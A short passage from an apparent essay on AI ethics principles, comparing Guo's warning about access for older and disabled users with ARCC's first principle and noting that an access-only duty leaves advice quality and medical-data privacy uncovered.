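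Guo's warning about old and disabled users comes closest. It puts a duty on designers and closely matches the first principle of ARCC, that AI should be available to as many people as possible, though Guo did not cite ARCC. But it covers only access, so a hearing-aid app could meet it fully and still give bad advice or leak its users' medical data.
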